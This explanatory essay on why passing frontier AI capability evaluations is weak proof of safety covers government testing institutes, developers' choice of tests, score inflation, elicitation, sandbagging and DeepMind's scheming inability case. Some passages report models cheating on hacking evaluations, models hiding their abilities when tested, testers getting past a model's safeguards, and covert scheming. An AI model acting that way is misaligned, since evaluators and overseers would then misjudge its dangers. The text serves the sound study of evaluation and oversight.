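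These models fell short of CB-2, so Anthropic did not give them that label, but it kept their protections against known weapons and added more for the strongest ones. A one-sided filter would have treated all of these models alike. Anthropic did not, and it placed wider restrictions on Mythos 5 than on Opus 5 although both fell short of CB-2.

The published scores don't explain that difference very well. On the current version of the virology test with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Opus 5 scored 0.55. On the previous version, Opus 5 was ahead, 0.59 to 0.56.

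## What happens when a pass is treated as a certificate of safety?

When a developer reports that its tests found no danger, customers and governments can easily take this to mean that the model is safe. The government institutes that test AI models reject that interpretation. Treating a pass as proof of safety also makes a pass more valuable, and the people who want one can often influence the test. For example, a developer may choose a test that some dangerous models will pass, and teachers in New York used to raise the marks of students who had narrowly failed.

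A pass means that particular testers found no danger in one version of a model, using particular tasks and limited time and computing power. Calling the model safe is a prediction about everything people will do with it. Justifying that prediction requires knowing how often the tests miss danger, how likely danger was to begin with, which dangers nobody tested for, and how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier example of a hard test, a model that passed still had a 9% chance of being dangerous.

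### How a finding becomes a label

A claim can go further than the tests behind it even if nobody calls the model safe, as with the undersized evaluations that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, examines a smaller gap in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o. OpenAI tested how well the model could persuade people. Under thresholds set beforehand, the model's voice output was low risk and its text output "marginally" crossed from low to medium, but OpenAI gave the model a single persuasion rating of medium. Samadi argues that people repeat the category more readily than the qualification. Here the rating made the voice output look riskier than its own result did, so it wasn't false reassurance. But a "low" rating based on results just under the threshold would reassure people more than the results justified.

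Another of Samadi's warnings matters more for anyone who wants a certificate. Developers sometimes report a model's results with its filters and other safeguards switched on. Readers may then think the model itself is safe, when the safety comes from the safeguards and is lost if a thief copies the model and runs it without them.

Developers and buyers can also use the same word differently. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute, 2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken terms such as "safety case" from safety engineering and weakened them. Engineers in older fields judge a system against an agreed limit on risk. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr recommended an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have agreed on no such limit for AI, so a developer can't show that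 its model meets one. Khlaaf and Myers West worry most about the armed forces, which may buy AI systems that seem to comply with established defence standards but don't. They want democratic institutions, rather than developers, to set the limits.

Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* warns companies that buy AI that even the most trusted suppliers can't guarantee safety. It reports that OpenAI and Anthropic submitted models to the British institute but objected that British and American testers use different methods. A model could do well on one country's tests and badly on the other's, so a buyer who hears that a model "passed government testing" needs to ask which tests it passed.

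### What government testers say their results mean

Britain's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, wrote in a description of its approach that its evaluations are not comprehensive assessments and that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". It gives developers feedback without any warranty of accuracy. It is not a regulator, and it leaves responsibility for a release with the developer. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, so outsiders can't judge how much a good result is worth.

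Later that year, the AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to serve as certification. The Institute had found that a model's performance can vary greatly between kinds of hacking, so a low score on one kind can't show how much help the model would give with another.

The institute also described a tiered system in which quick automated tests come first, and worrying or surprising results trigger slower tests that involve experts. A model that shows nothing worrying at first may therefore get no closer look, and its pass then depends on the tests the institute trusts least. The institute acknowledged that it did not yet know when the quick tests could replace the thorough ones. *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (MLex, 2026) reports that the institute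 warned in July 2026 that tests with small computing budgets can underestimate what a model can do.

A joint test by the British and American institutes shows how much such a report differs from a certificate. Before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, the institutes compared it with three other models, one from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the American institute, gives the results in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. On 40 public hacking challenges, the new model solved 32.5% and the best of the others solved 35%. On a set of apprentice-level tasks chosen by the British institute, it solved 36%, compared with 29% for the best of the others. In biology, it mostly did much worse than human experts, but with specialised software it sometimes beat them.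 Both institutes could usually get past its safeguards.

None of these tests had a pass mark. The institutes called their findings preliminary and warned that the safeguard results alone could not determine the model's risks. Comparing a new model with existing ones can show at most that it adds little to the existing danger. Yet a developer in Anthropic's position could truthfully say that two governments had tested its model before release, and many people would take that as approval.

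The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release, including in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so it can see what the underlying model can do. NIST lists the aims as sharing information, encouraging "voluntary product improvements" and keeping the government informed about AI capabilities. NIST mentions no pass mark and no power to block a release.

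Such tests can still be useful. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, a column first published by Forbes, notes that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. Fixing a vulnerability helps whether or not the testers think the resulting model is safe.

### Tests that outsiders can't check

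In June 2026 a presidential order set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks developers who have chosen to take part for up to 30 days' access to those models before anyone else gets them. The Federation objects that no outside expert can catch a mistake, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors because they don't depend on developers' money.

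The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not published it. If a developer announced that its model had stayed below a classified threshold, the public could not tell how reassuring that was.

CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff were informally answering to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A good result from the centre may still inform officials, but the public has little way to check it.

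Politics can also determine who tests a model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that the British institute would not get access to the two companies' new models, and that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share unreleased models with the institute. It dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The lack of a British test that autumn was therefore not a sign that a developer had something to hide.

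### When the developer chooses the test

A developer that chooses its own test can get more approvals without cheating. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that choosing which evidence to gather can sway even a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows the chooser's motives and is told every result truthfully.

Their main example is a prosecutor facing a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A perfect investigation would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor instead designs one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it incriminates is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60, knowing that half are innocent.

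The same reasoning applies to AI models. Suppose that 60% of models are safe and that a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 90% sure the model is safe. Without a test, the regulator approves nothing. The developer doesn't know in advance whether its model is safe, and wants approval either way.

The developer has no reason to fail a safe model, so its best test passes all of them. Let $d$ be the share of dangerous models that the test also passes. By Bayes' rule,

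$$P(\text{safe} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4d}$$

The regulator approves a model that passes if the probability that it is safe is at least 0.9. This requires $0.6 \ge 0.54 + 0.36d$, or $d \le 1/6$, where $d$ is the share of dangerous models that pass. The developer therefore chooses a test that passes one dangerous model in six, so $0.6 + 0.4/6$, or two thirds, of all models pass. Any model that fails is dangerous, because safe models never fail. A model that passes still has a 10% chance of being dangerous, which is the most the regulator will tolerate.

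No other test could get more models approved. At least 90% of the approved models must be safe, and only 60% of all models are safe, so the regulator can approve at most $0.6/0.9$ of all models, which is again two thirds.

With 900 models, 540 of them safe, the developer's options look like this:

| Test | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Models approved |
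|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | – | – | 0 |
| Perfect test | 540 | 0 | 0% | 540 |
| Passes one dangerous model in six | 540 | 60 | 10% | 600 |
| Passes one dangerous model in five | 540 | 72 | 11.8% | 0 |

The developer's choice gets 60 more models approved than a perfect test would, and all 60 are dangerous. A regulator that tolerates a risk of exactly 10% must think that releasing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. The harm from the 60 dangerous models therefore cancels the good from the 540 safe ones, leaving the regulator no better off than if it had refused all 600.

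In the terms used earlier, this is a hard test with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 83%. A developer with no bad intent could end up with such a test just by being very careful to avoid false alarms.

The limit of 600 approvals exists only because the regulator works out how much evidence of safety a pass provides. If it treated every pass as a certificate of safety, the developer could use a test that all 900 models pass, and 40% of the approved models would be dangerous.

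### Where the persuasion model breaks down

The regulator has to know how the test works. If it believes that the test passes one in six dangerous models when it actually passes one in two, 720 models pass and 25% of them are dangerous. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this assumption reasonable in medical research, because major journals only consider trials whose designs were registered before patients enrolled. A developer that tries several tests and publishes only the most favorable one violates the assumption.

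The developer and the regulator also have to agree on how common dangerous models are. If only half of all models are safe, the same test leaves a 14% risk after a pass. A regulator that knows this approves nothing, while one that still believes 60% are safe accepts more risk than it means to. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is, facing a judge who does. A developer in that position would be rash to aim for exactly a 90% chance that a passing model is safe. A slight misjudgement could lead the regulator to reject every model, so the developer has reason to choose a stricter test.

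Honest reporting matters too. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, an official body sometimes issues its true report and sometimes whatever message an interested party wants, and the audience can't tell which. Suppose the developer can dictate one result in ten and always dictates a pass. To keep the risk after a pass within 10%, the official test can then pass only about 7% of dangerous models. If the developer can dictate one result in five, even a perfect official test leaves a risk of 11.8% after a pass, so the regulator rejects every model. Developers therefore benefit from testers they can't influence when regulators are alert.

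In Kamenica and Gentzkow's basic model, the prosecutor also controls all the evidence, and they mention that an unexpected witness would upset the prosecutor's plan. In the AI example, an outside evaluation or a report of misuse could have the same effect. The developer's best test leaves the regulator indifferent between approving and refusing a model that passes, so any further bad news about that model would lead to a refusal.

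This example assumes that the developer cares only about approval. A developer that expects to pay for any harm its model causes has a reason to want the 60 dangerous models caught.

### Should a pass protect a developer in court?

Some proposals would reduce that expected cost for developers that accept outside review. In its 2025 form, California's Senate Bill 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. It did not become law that year.

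The main argument for such protection is that developers need a reason to submit to outside review, which takes time and may expose trade secrets. They would also know in advance what courts will expect of them. But injured people would find it harder to get compensation because of a test they had no say in, and a protected developer would have less reason to look for dangers that the certifier had missed. If developers could choose between certifiers, they might also pick the most lenient, which would recreate the problem of developers choosing their own tests.

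American law on medical devices suggests a compromise, because a manufacturer's protection from lawsuits depends on what the regulator's review examined. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over a pacemaker that the Food and Drug Administration had cleared as substantially equivalent to devices already on the market. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Court barred most such lawsuits over devices that had gone through full approval, in which the agency examines whether a device is safe and effective. The full review took about 1,200 hours on average, and the equivalence review about 20.

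The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resembled the lighter review, since the institutes compared the model with others already available. A developer could still cite such a test as evidence that it had been careful, but it would have trouble citing the test as proof that its model was safe when the testers had disclaimed that conclusion.

### The pile-up at 65

The people who grade an exam can change who passes, even when a government writes the exam and sets the pass mark. The Regents exams are New York State's high school exit exams. Students needed at least 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for a standard diploma and, for some years, 55 for a lesser one. Until 2012, teachers at a student's own school graded the papers.

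Students were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 on the English exam and 14 times as likely on the history exam, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education. Better studying could not have caused this, because students could hardly aim for exactly 65 when only the graders had the charts that turned raw marks into final scores.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues measured the effect using New York City's records in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just below a cut-off, or about 6% of all the tests taken. Teachers did this in all kinds of schools, but the share of marginal scores they inflated varied from 24% at a school near the low end to almost 60% at one near the high end.

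One cause was a rule that teachers had to mark a maths or science paper again if it first scored between 60 and 64. This would raise the pass rate even if graders were honest, because papers that passed by luck were not marked again. If a borderline student has a 50% chance of passing at each marking, a second marking after a failure raises the overall chance to 75%. But Dee and colleagues found inflated scores in every subject, including those without the rule, and concluded that teachers were deliberately helping students pass.

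Two reforms ended the score inflation without removing the cut-offs. In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking papers that fell just short, and the inflation fell by about 80%. In 2012 it moved marking to central sites, where teachers graded papers from other schools, and the inflation disappeared.

Dee and colleagues found that incentives tied to teachers' pay or schools' ratings couldn't explain the score inflation, and they think many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of failing. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points. But it also lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by about 10 points, apparently because some students moved on without learning the basics.

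A similar study of AI developers would be hard to do because it would need thousands of results around a shared numerical cut-off. Developers test only a few models a year, against thresholds they mostly define in words. METR's figure of 1.97 for Anthropic, just under the threshold of two, looks suspicious in the same way as a Regents score of 65. But one number can't show clustering, and Anthropic later declared the threshold met.

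Cheating by the models themselves is better documented. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. That is a different problem, and in a capability evaluation it has the opposite effect, because a model that cheats its way to a high score looks more dangerous than it is.

The New York evidence is still relevant to AI developers because they often judge their own models' test results. Anthropic's staff decide whether a doubtful biology result counts as crossing a threshold, much as New York's teachers decided whether an essay deserved one more point. The teachers' case shows that even well-meaning people can become biased towards a pass when they make such judgements.

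### The case for a hard line

A fixed pass mark is worth having despite these problems because it is hard to argue away. When Anthropic dropped the number, outsiders could no longer check its safety margin. The AI Security Institute, despite its doubts about certification, eventually wants to define in advance which results count as crossing a threshold. In New York, the state could see that something was wrong because scores clustered at a fixed pass mark.

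The persuasion model gives a less obvious argument for a strict cut-off that the regulator can't relax. Suppose the law required 99% confidence that a model was safe. The developer's best test would then pass only one in 66 dangerous models, and the regulator would approve about 545 of the 900 models, roughly five of them dangerous. If a dangerous release does nine times as much harm as a safe one does good, the regulator would get about 91% of the benefit of a perfect test. A regulator free to use its judgement would get none of that benefit, because it would approve any model that was 90% likely to be safe, and the developer would design the test to just reach that level.

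This depends on whether the developer can build a test that good. If the best available test passes one dangerous model in 20, a model that passes still has a 3% chance of being dangerous, so a rule requiring 99% confidence also blocks all 540 safe models. The flexible regulator would have approved them and achieved a better overall result. A strict rule can therefore do more harm than good while tests are poor, which is roughly the objection developers make to fixing thresholds years in advance.

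Slow reviews are another worry. Carvao quotes Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who fears that reviews before release would make innovation "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley." IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wants reviews to take days or weeks. Carvao proposes that Congress define a narrow class of models and risks and set deadlines. Carvao also warns that without legal limits, a safety review could turn into a licensing system. China already requires security assessments for some public AI services, as part of a system that also controls what content those services can produce.

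A rule can also be strict about failures without treating a pass as a certificate of safety. In Britain, most cars more than three years old must pass an annual inspection, the MOT test, to be driven on public roads. A driver with a valid MOT certificate can still be fined for dangerously worn brakes. A law on AI could likewise keep failing models off the market and still hold developers responsible for harm done by models that pass.

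## Why can a dangerous model pass, and what makes a pass stronger evidence?

A dangerous model can pass a capability evaluation even if everyone involved is honest. The testers may give it too little time or too few tools, choose tasks that don't reflect the real danger, or test a different version from the one the developer releases. The tests may become outdated as models improve, and a model may recognise that it is being tested or perform below its ability. Each problem has at least a partial remedy, and a pass is stronger evidence if the developer can show that it used these remedies.

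### Testers who try less hard than attackers

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out all that a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much a small computing budget can understate a model's ability. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On most of these, they let the models submit answers repeatedly and use ten to a thousand times as many tokens per task as evaluations usually allow. Scores in hacking, mathematics and some software tasks rose substantially with larger budgets. Newer models usually reached higher scores with large budgets, so a small fixed budget may understate the newest models most.

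AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability as a time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for a task that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task lengthened the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. A developer with a 10-hour threshold would have passed these models on the smaller budget but failed them on the larger one.

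A pass is stronger evidence when testers have more access and resources than any likely attacker, including a much larger budget and permission to train the model further. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) recommend training the model on examples of people completing the task. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability to do the task, at least by the methods in the examples.

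*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) shows why that last condition matters with a hypothetical model that solves hard physics problems best by running simulations. If every training example derives an exact answer mathematically, the training may steer the model away from simulations, and the testers would then underestimate its ability.

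*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a testing exercise in which one model regularly ran out of tokens on a set of hacking tasks, yet a much larger token budget hardly improved its success rate. Such a result is more reassuring than a single low score because it suggests that the model wasn't just short of tokens. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores can also level off because of limits on time or the number of steps.

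Extra computing seems to help most where a model can check its own work, as in hacking, where an attack either succeeds or fails. On a benchmark of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. Extra computing may therefore strengthen a pass less in biology, where useful feedback often comes from a laboratory.

A developer that claims its testers outdid the likely attackers also has to say who those attackers are and what they could do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's rules 50% on this point. The rules listed sensible elicitation methods but did not compare them with the efforts of any likely attacker.

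When a model acts on its own, testers have no human attacker to outdo. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that testers must then get close to the limit of what the model can do, and that it is unclear how anyone could justify claiming they had.

### Tasks that stand in for the danger

Testers can't ask a model to make a real weapon, so they use proxy tasks. As with the easy test described earlier, a model's failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if the dangerous task requires the skill being tested.

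Easier prerequisite tasks help because they show how far a model is from the dangerous capability. A developer worried about an unaided attack on a company's network could also test whether the model can exploit a known flaw with hints, exploit one without hints, and break into a small practice network. A model that manages only the first of these has a wide margin of safety, while one that fails only at the full attack has a narrow margin. Both models would pass an evaluation that tested only the full attack.

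AISI's results suggest how wide the margin needs to be. A larger budget alone made the estimated horizon seven times as long, so a model tested on the small budget could appear well below a threshold it had already crossed. Better tools or further training might add to the effect.

Tests may also fail to cover every ability that an attack requires. Balesni and colleagues describe how testers could make their coverage explicit by mapping those abilities and how they depend on one another, writing tasks for each ability, estimating the model's chance of completing each task, and combining the estimates. Evaluators usually leave some of these steps implicit, which makes it hard for an outsider to notice an untested ability.

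More experts and outside scrutiny would help, but there is no agreed way to show that the list of routes to harm is complete. Completeness is easier to establish for misuse than for models acting on their own, because specialists can reasonably hope to anticipate most of what a criminal would think of. A model acting on its own might find a route that no person would try and that doesn't need the prerequisite skill.

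### The tested system and the released one

A developer can test a model with its safeguards on or off, and the two results measure different things. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* with four models that are now old. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to set off safety filters. They then turned the questions into realistic requests for help with a chemical weapon and counted how often each model complied.

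| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o on the knowledge test alone, but about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro on the compliance test alone. A regulator needs both results because o1's refusals would give little protection if a thief copied the model and trained it to comply, while Gemini 1.5 Pro would still have less knowledge of chemistry. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so the questions are only a stand-in for a proper test of the underlying models.

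The released system can also change after the test, because developers update models, connect them to new tools and give them memory of earlier conversations. Clymer and colleagues mention a model that can't help make a biological weapon until it has learned from hundreds of conversations with biology professors. The remedy is to test the whole system that people will use, and to test it again after any important change.

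No developer can test every combination of tools, users and permissions, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that untested combinations create uncertainty but don't prove that a model has a hidden dangerous ability.

Retesting is also of limited use if the developer can't act on the result. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can modify the model and nobody can recall it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore argues that developers who plan to publish weights should do elicitation testing before release. It also recommends that every developer publish its results as a lower bound on what the model can do, along with the test conditions.

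### Tests that models outgrow

The longest task in the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) set of short hacking exercises would take a person 12 hours. AISI reported that two 2026 models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, succeeded at nearly 100% of the longest tasks, even with only 2.5 million tokens. The tests could not show where these models would begin to fail, so the upper limits on their estimated time horizons were very high. If a developer had set its threshold at 40 hours, these tasks could not have shown whether either model was below it. The 14-hour estimate for the larger token budget is also an extrapolation, since no task in the set is that long.

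Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when harder tests are scarce. They put danger on a single scale and assume that a test can detect a level of danger only if the model has reached it. If $y^*$ is the threshold, $y_t$ is the model's true level and $r(u)$ is the rate at which tests detect danger at level $u$, then

$$P(\text{crossing missed}) = \exp\left(-\int_{y^*}^{y_t} r(u)\,du\right)$$

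A test can show that a model has crossed the threshold only if the test's difficulty lies between the threshold and the model's true level. Models below the threshold can also succeed at easier tests, and the model being tested fails at harder ones.

In an invented example, the threshold is 5 and a model has reached 10. With a detection rate of 0.5 throughout, the chance of missing the crossing is $e^{-2.5}$, or 8%. If the developer has few tests above level 6, so that the rate there drops to 0.1, the chance rises to $e^{-0.9}$, or 41%. With the same shortage of tests and a threshold of 8, the chance is 82%. The example shows why a developer needs plenty of tests just above its threshold, and needs them before its models reach that range.

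Harder tests take longer to write. Bova and colleagues also find that a developer that spends its whole budget on tests around a distant threshold can't see how quickly its models are approaching that threshold, and may conclude from a series of passes that it has plenty of time. They recommend splitting the budget between harder tests and tests near the models' current level.

### Models that do less than they can

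A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or deliberately perform below its ability. More computing doesn't necessarily help, because the model may take longer and still fail.

Training a model on good examples may make a pass stronger evidence, since a model that has learned to do very similar tasks well should find it hard to feign inability. This assumes that the model can't resist the training, and that the examples are at least as good as the model's own best work. Balesni and colleagues note that in a task with many steps, the model's earlier actions can lead to situations unlike those in the examples, and nobody knows whether a very capable model could then go back to underperforming.

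Testers can also compare a series of increasingly capable models and investigate any unexpected drop in performance. But AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a drop on one task is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance. A drop across a group of related tasks would be more suspicious.

### Measuring how often a test misses

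A developer could measure a test's sensitivity with Kaur's positive controls, which are models known to have the dangerous ability. It could train several different models to do the dangerous task, or a harmless task that needs the same skills, and confirm by another method that each can do it. It would then mix these controls with ordinary models and give them all to testers who don't know which are which. The test's sensitivity is the share of the controls that fail it.

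The testers must use their normal budget and methods, because the aim is to measure the evaluation the developer relies on. If they detect 18 of 20 controls, the best estimate of the sensitivity is 90%, but the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is only 72%. With the earlier starting estimate of a 20% chance of danger and a false alarm rate of 2%, a model that passes would have a 2.5% chance of being dangerous if the sensitivity is 90%, and about a 7% chance if it is 72%.

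AISI has already made something close to such a measurement. The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model that AISI tested could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a developer counted a model as dangerous only if it completed the attack, but stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, every model that AISI had shown could complete the attack would pass, and the test's sensitivity for those models would be zero.

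The main weakness of positive controls is that they may be easier to detect than the models a developer should worry about. A model trained for a task may show the ability as soon as someone asks, whereas another model may need the right tools or prompts. Developers could train some controls to underperform, but a model that learned by itself to hide an ability might hide it differently. Controls that have the real ability are also dangerous, so the developer has to keep them secure.

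### What a score adds

Suppose a developer decides that a model passes if it solves fewer than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. One model solves 4 tasks out of 10 and another solves 80 out of 200, so both score 40% and pass. But the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 69% for the first model and 33% to 47% for the second. If the tasks are a fair sample of the ones that matter, the second model is probably below the threshold, but the first may well be above it. Reporting only that both models passed would hide this difference.

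The same problem affects comparisons between models. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a forum post about METR's time horizons, points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was plainly more capable.

AISI recommends reporting a curve that shows how a model's score changes with the computing budget. If the model scores 40% with both 10 million and 50 million tokens, an attacker with more money may not get much further. If the score rises from 25% to 40% over that range, it will probably keep rising with a larger budget, and 40% is only where the testers stopped. Governments can use the curve to apply their own thresholds at the budgets that concern them, such as a high budget for well-funded attackers or a low one for ordinary criminals.

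Even a very narrow confidence interval covers only chance variation, not a missing tool or a badly chosen task.

### The inability argument

A developer can combine this evidence in a safety case. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which concludes that a model is safe because it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction on it. Clymer and colleagues compare it to arguing that a robber won't steal a diamond because the robber is an infant. The argument has six steps:

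1. Specialists identify the ways in which people or the model itself could cause a catastrophe.
2. They design proxy tasks that a model must be able to do to carry out any of those plans.
3. The model can't do the proxy tasks, even after training on examples.
4. The training would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or somebody modifies it.
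6. The specialists are good enough, compared with attackers and the model itself, at finding dangerous plans.

Only the third step is a test result. The others are assumptions about the test, the attackers and the future, and the argument needs all of them. If each step had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all six are right would be only 74%. If any step is wrong, the argument no longer rules out a catastrophe, though one won't necessarily follow. Clymer and colleagues suggest 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe, so a developer would need either much more confidence in each step or other reasons to expect safety.

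A wide margin supports several steps at once. If a model fails even at much easier tasks, then somewhat better tools, a cleverer attacker or a little more learning are unlikely to make it dangerous. Clymer and colleagues give GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, as an example of a model unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They think inability arguments can be strong but will stop working as models become more useful, because a model that could do half of all intellectual work would probably have some dangerous abilities too. Developers would then have to rely more on restrictions and monitoring, or on evidence that the model behaves well.

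Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Under their proposal, development should stop if the justification is inadequate. This would be a severe rule, since they also say that many of the assumptions can't currently be justified well. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the requirement to stop, because outsiders could see which step of an argument was weakest.

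### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that a model's developers do not want. According to an outside review, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026), DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm. These were stealth equal to that of the best humans and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both and concluded that it did not have what it would need.

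Since the model would need both abilities, showing that it lacked either one would be enough. Testing for both helps guard against error, but less so if both results could be wrong for the same reason. If DeepMind had a 10% chance of being wrong about each ability, and the errors were independent, it would be wrong about both only 1% of the time. If the model had deliberately underperformed on both sets of tests, that chance could be as high as 10%.

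The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and publishing its tests, but were less impressed by what the tests covered. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's conclusion.

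They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

Their broader objection was that tests of behaviour alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. Engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show that the probability of failure is around one in a billion. Testing alone can't show this, because by the rule for zero successes it would take about three billion attempts without a failure. Other industries combine testing with analysis of the design, experience from use and checks on the organisation, while DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests.

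This objection is correct about what tests can prove, but it applies to any set of tests, however good. The complaint that the nine tests are similar is more useful, because DeepMind could respond by writing more varied ones.

The reviewers also disputed the idea that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They cited two accidents that needed no stealth. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a trading error cost the firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 2012. These examples are only partly convincing. Knight Capital's losses were below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which was over $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as significant harm to humanity, which arguably excludes the CrowdStrike outage too. Still, the outage shows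 that one bad change can get past ordinary checks and spread around the world.

DeepMind explained what it meant by its main claim before the project started, and had a chance to comment on a draft of the review. The claim was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, which is broader than a claim about scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen this wording deliberately because it assumed human oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. In its paper, DeepMind had acknowledged several of the weaknesses, including that the tests might be too specific and that the model might have underperformed, but still expected the case to hold in the near future.

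The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as research. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. If it was research, the gaps in the case matter less, and publishing it helped others see what a complete one would need.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) later included DeepMind's argument in an example of a larger safety case, where it only adds confidence to other arguments about controlling the model. This role seems more suitable for evidence that weakly supports the main conclusion.

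### Staged release and expiry dates

A developer can also treat a pass as provisional. In a staged release, it first gives the model to a small group of users and expands access only if it sees no serious problems. A mistake in the evaluation then does less damage, and the early use provides evidence that the tests couldn't.

If the first users in a limited release have three million conversations and the developer finds no serious incident, the upper limit on the rate is about one in a million. At that rate, a billion conversations after a full release could still produce a thousand incidents. The first users may also differ from later ones, especially if the developer chose people it trusted. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published.

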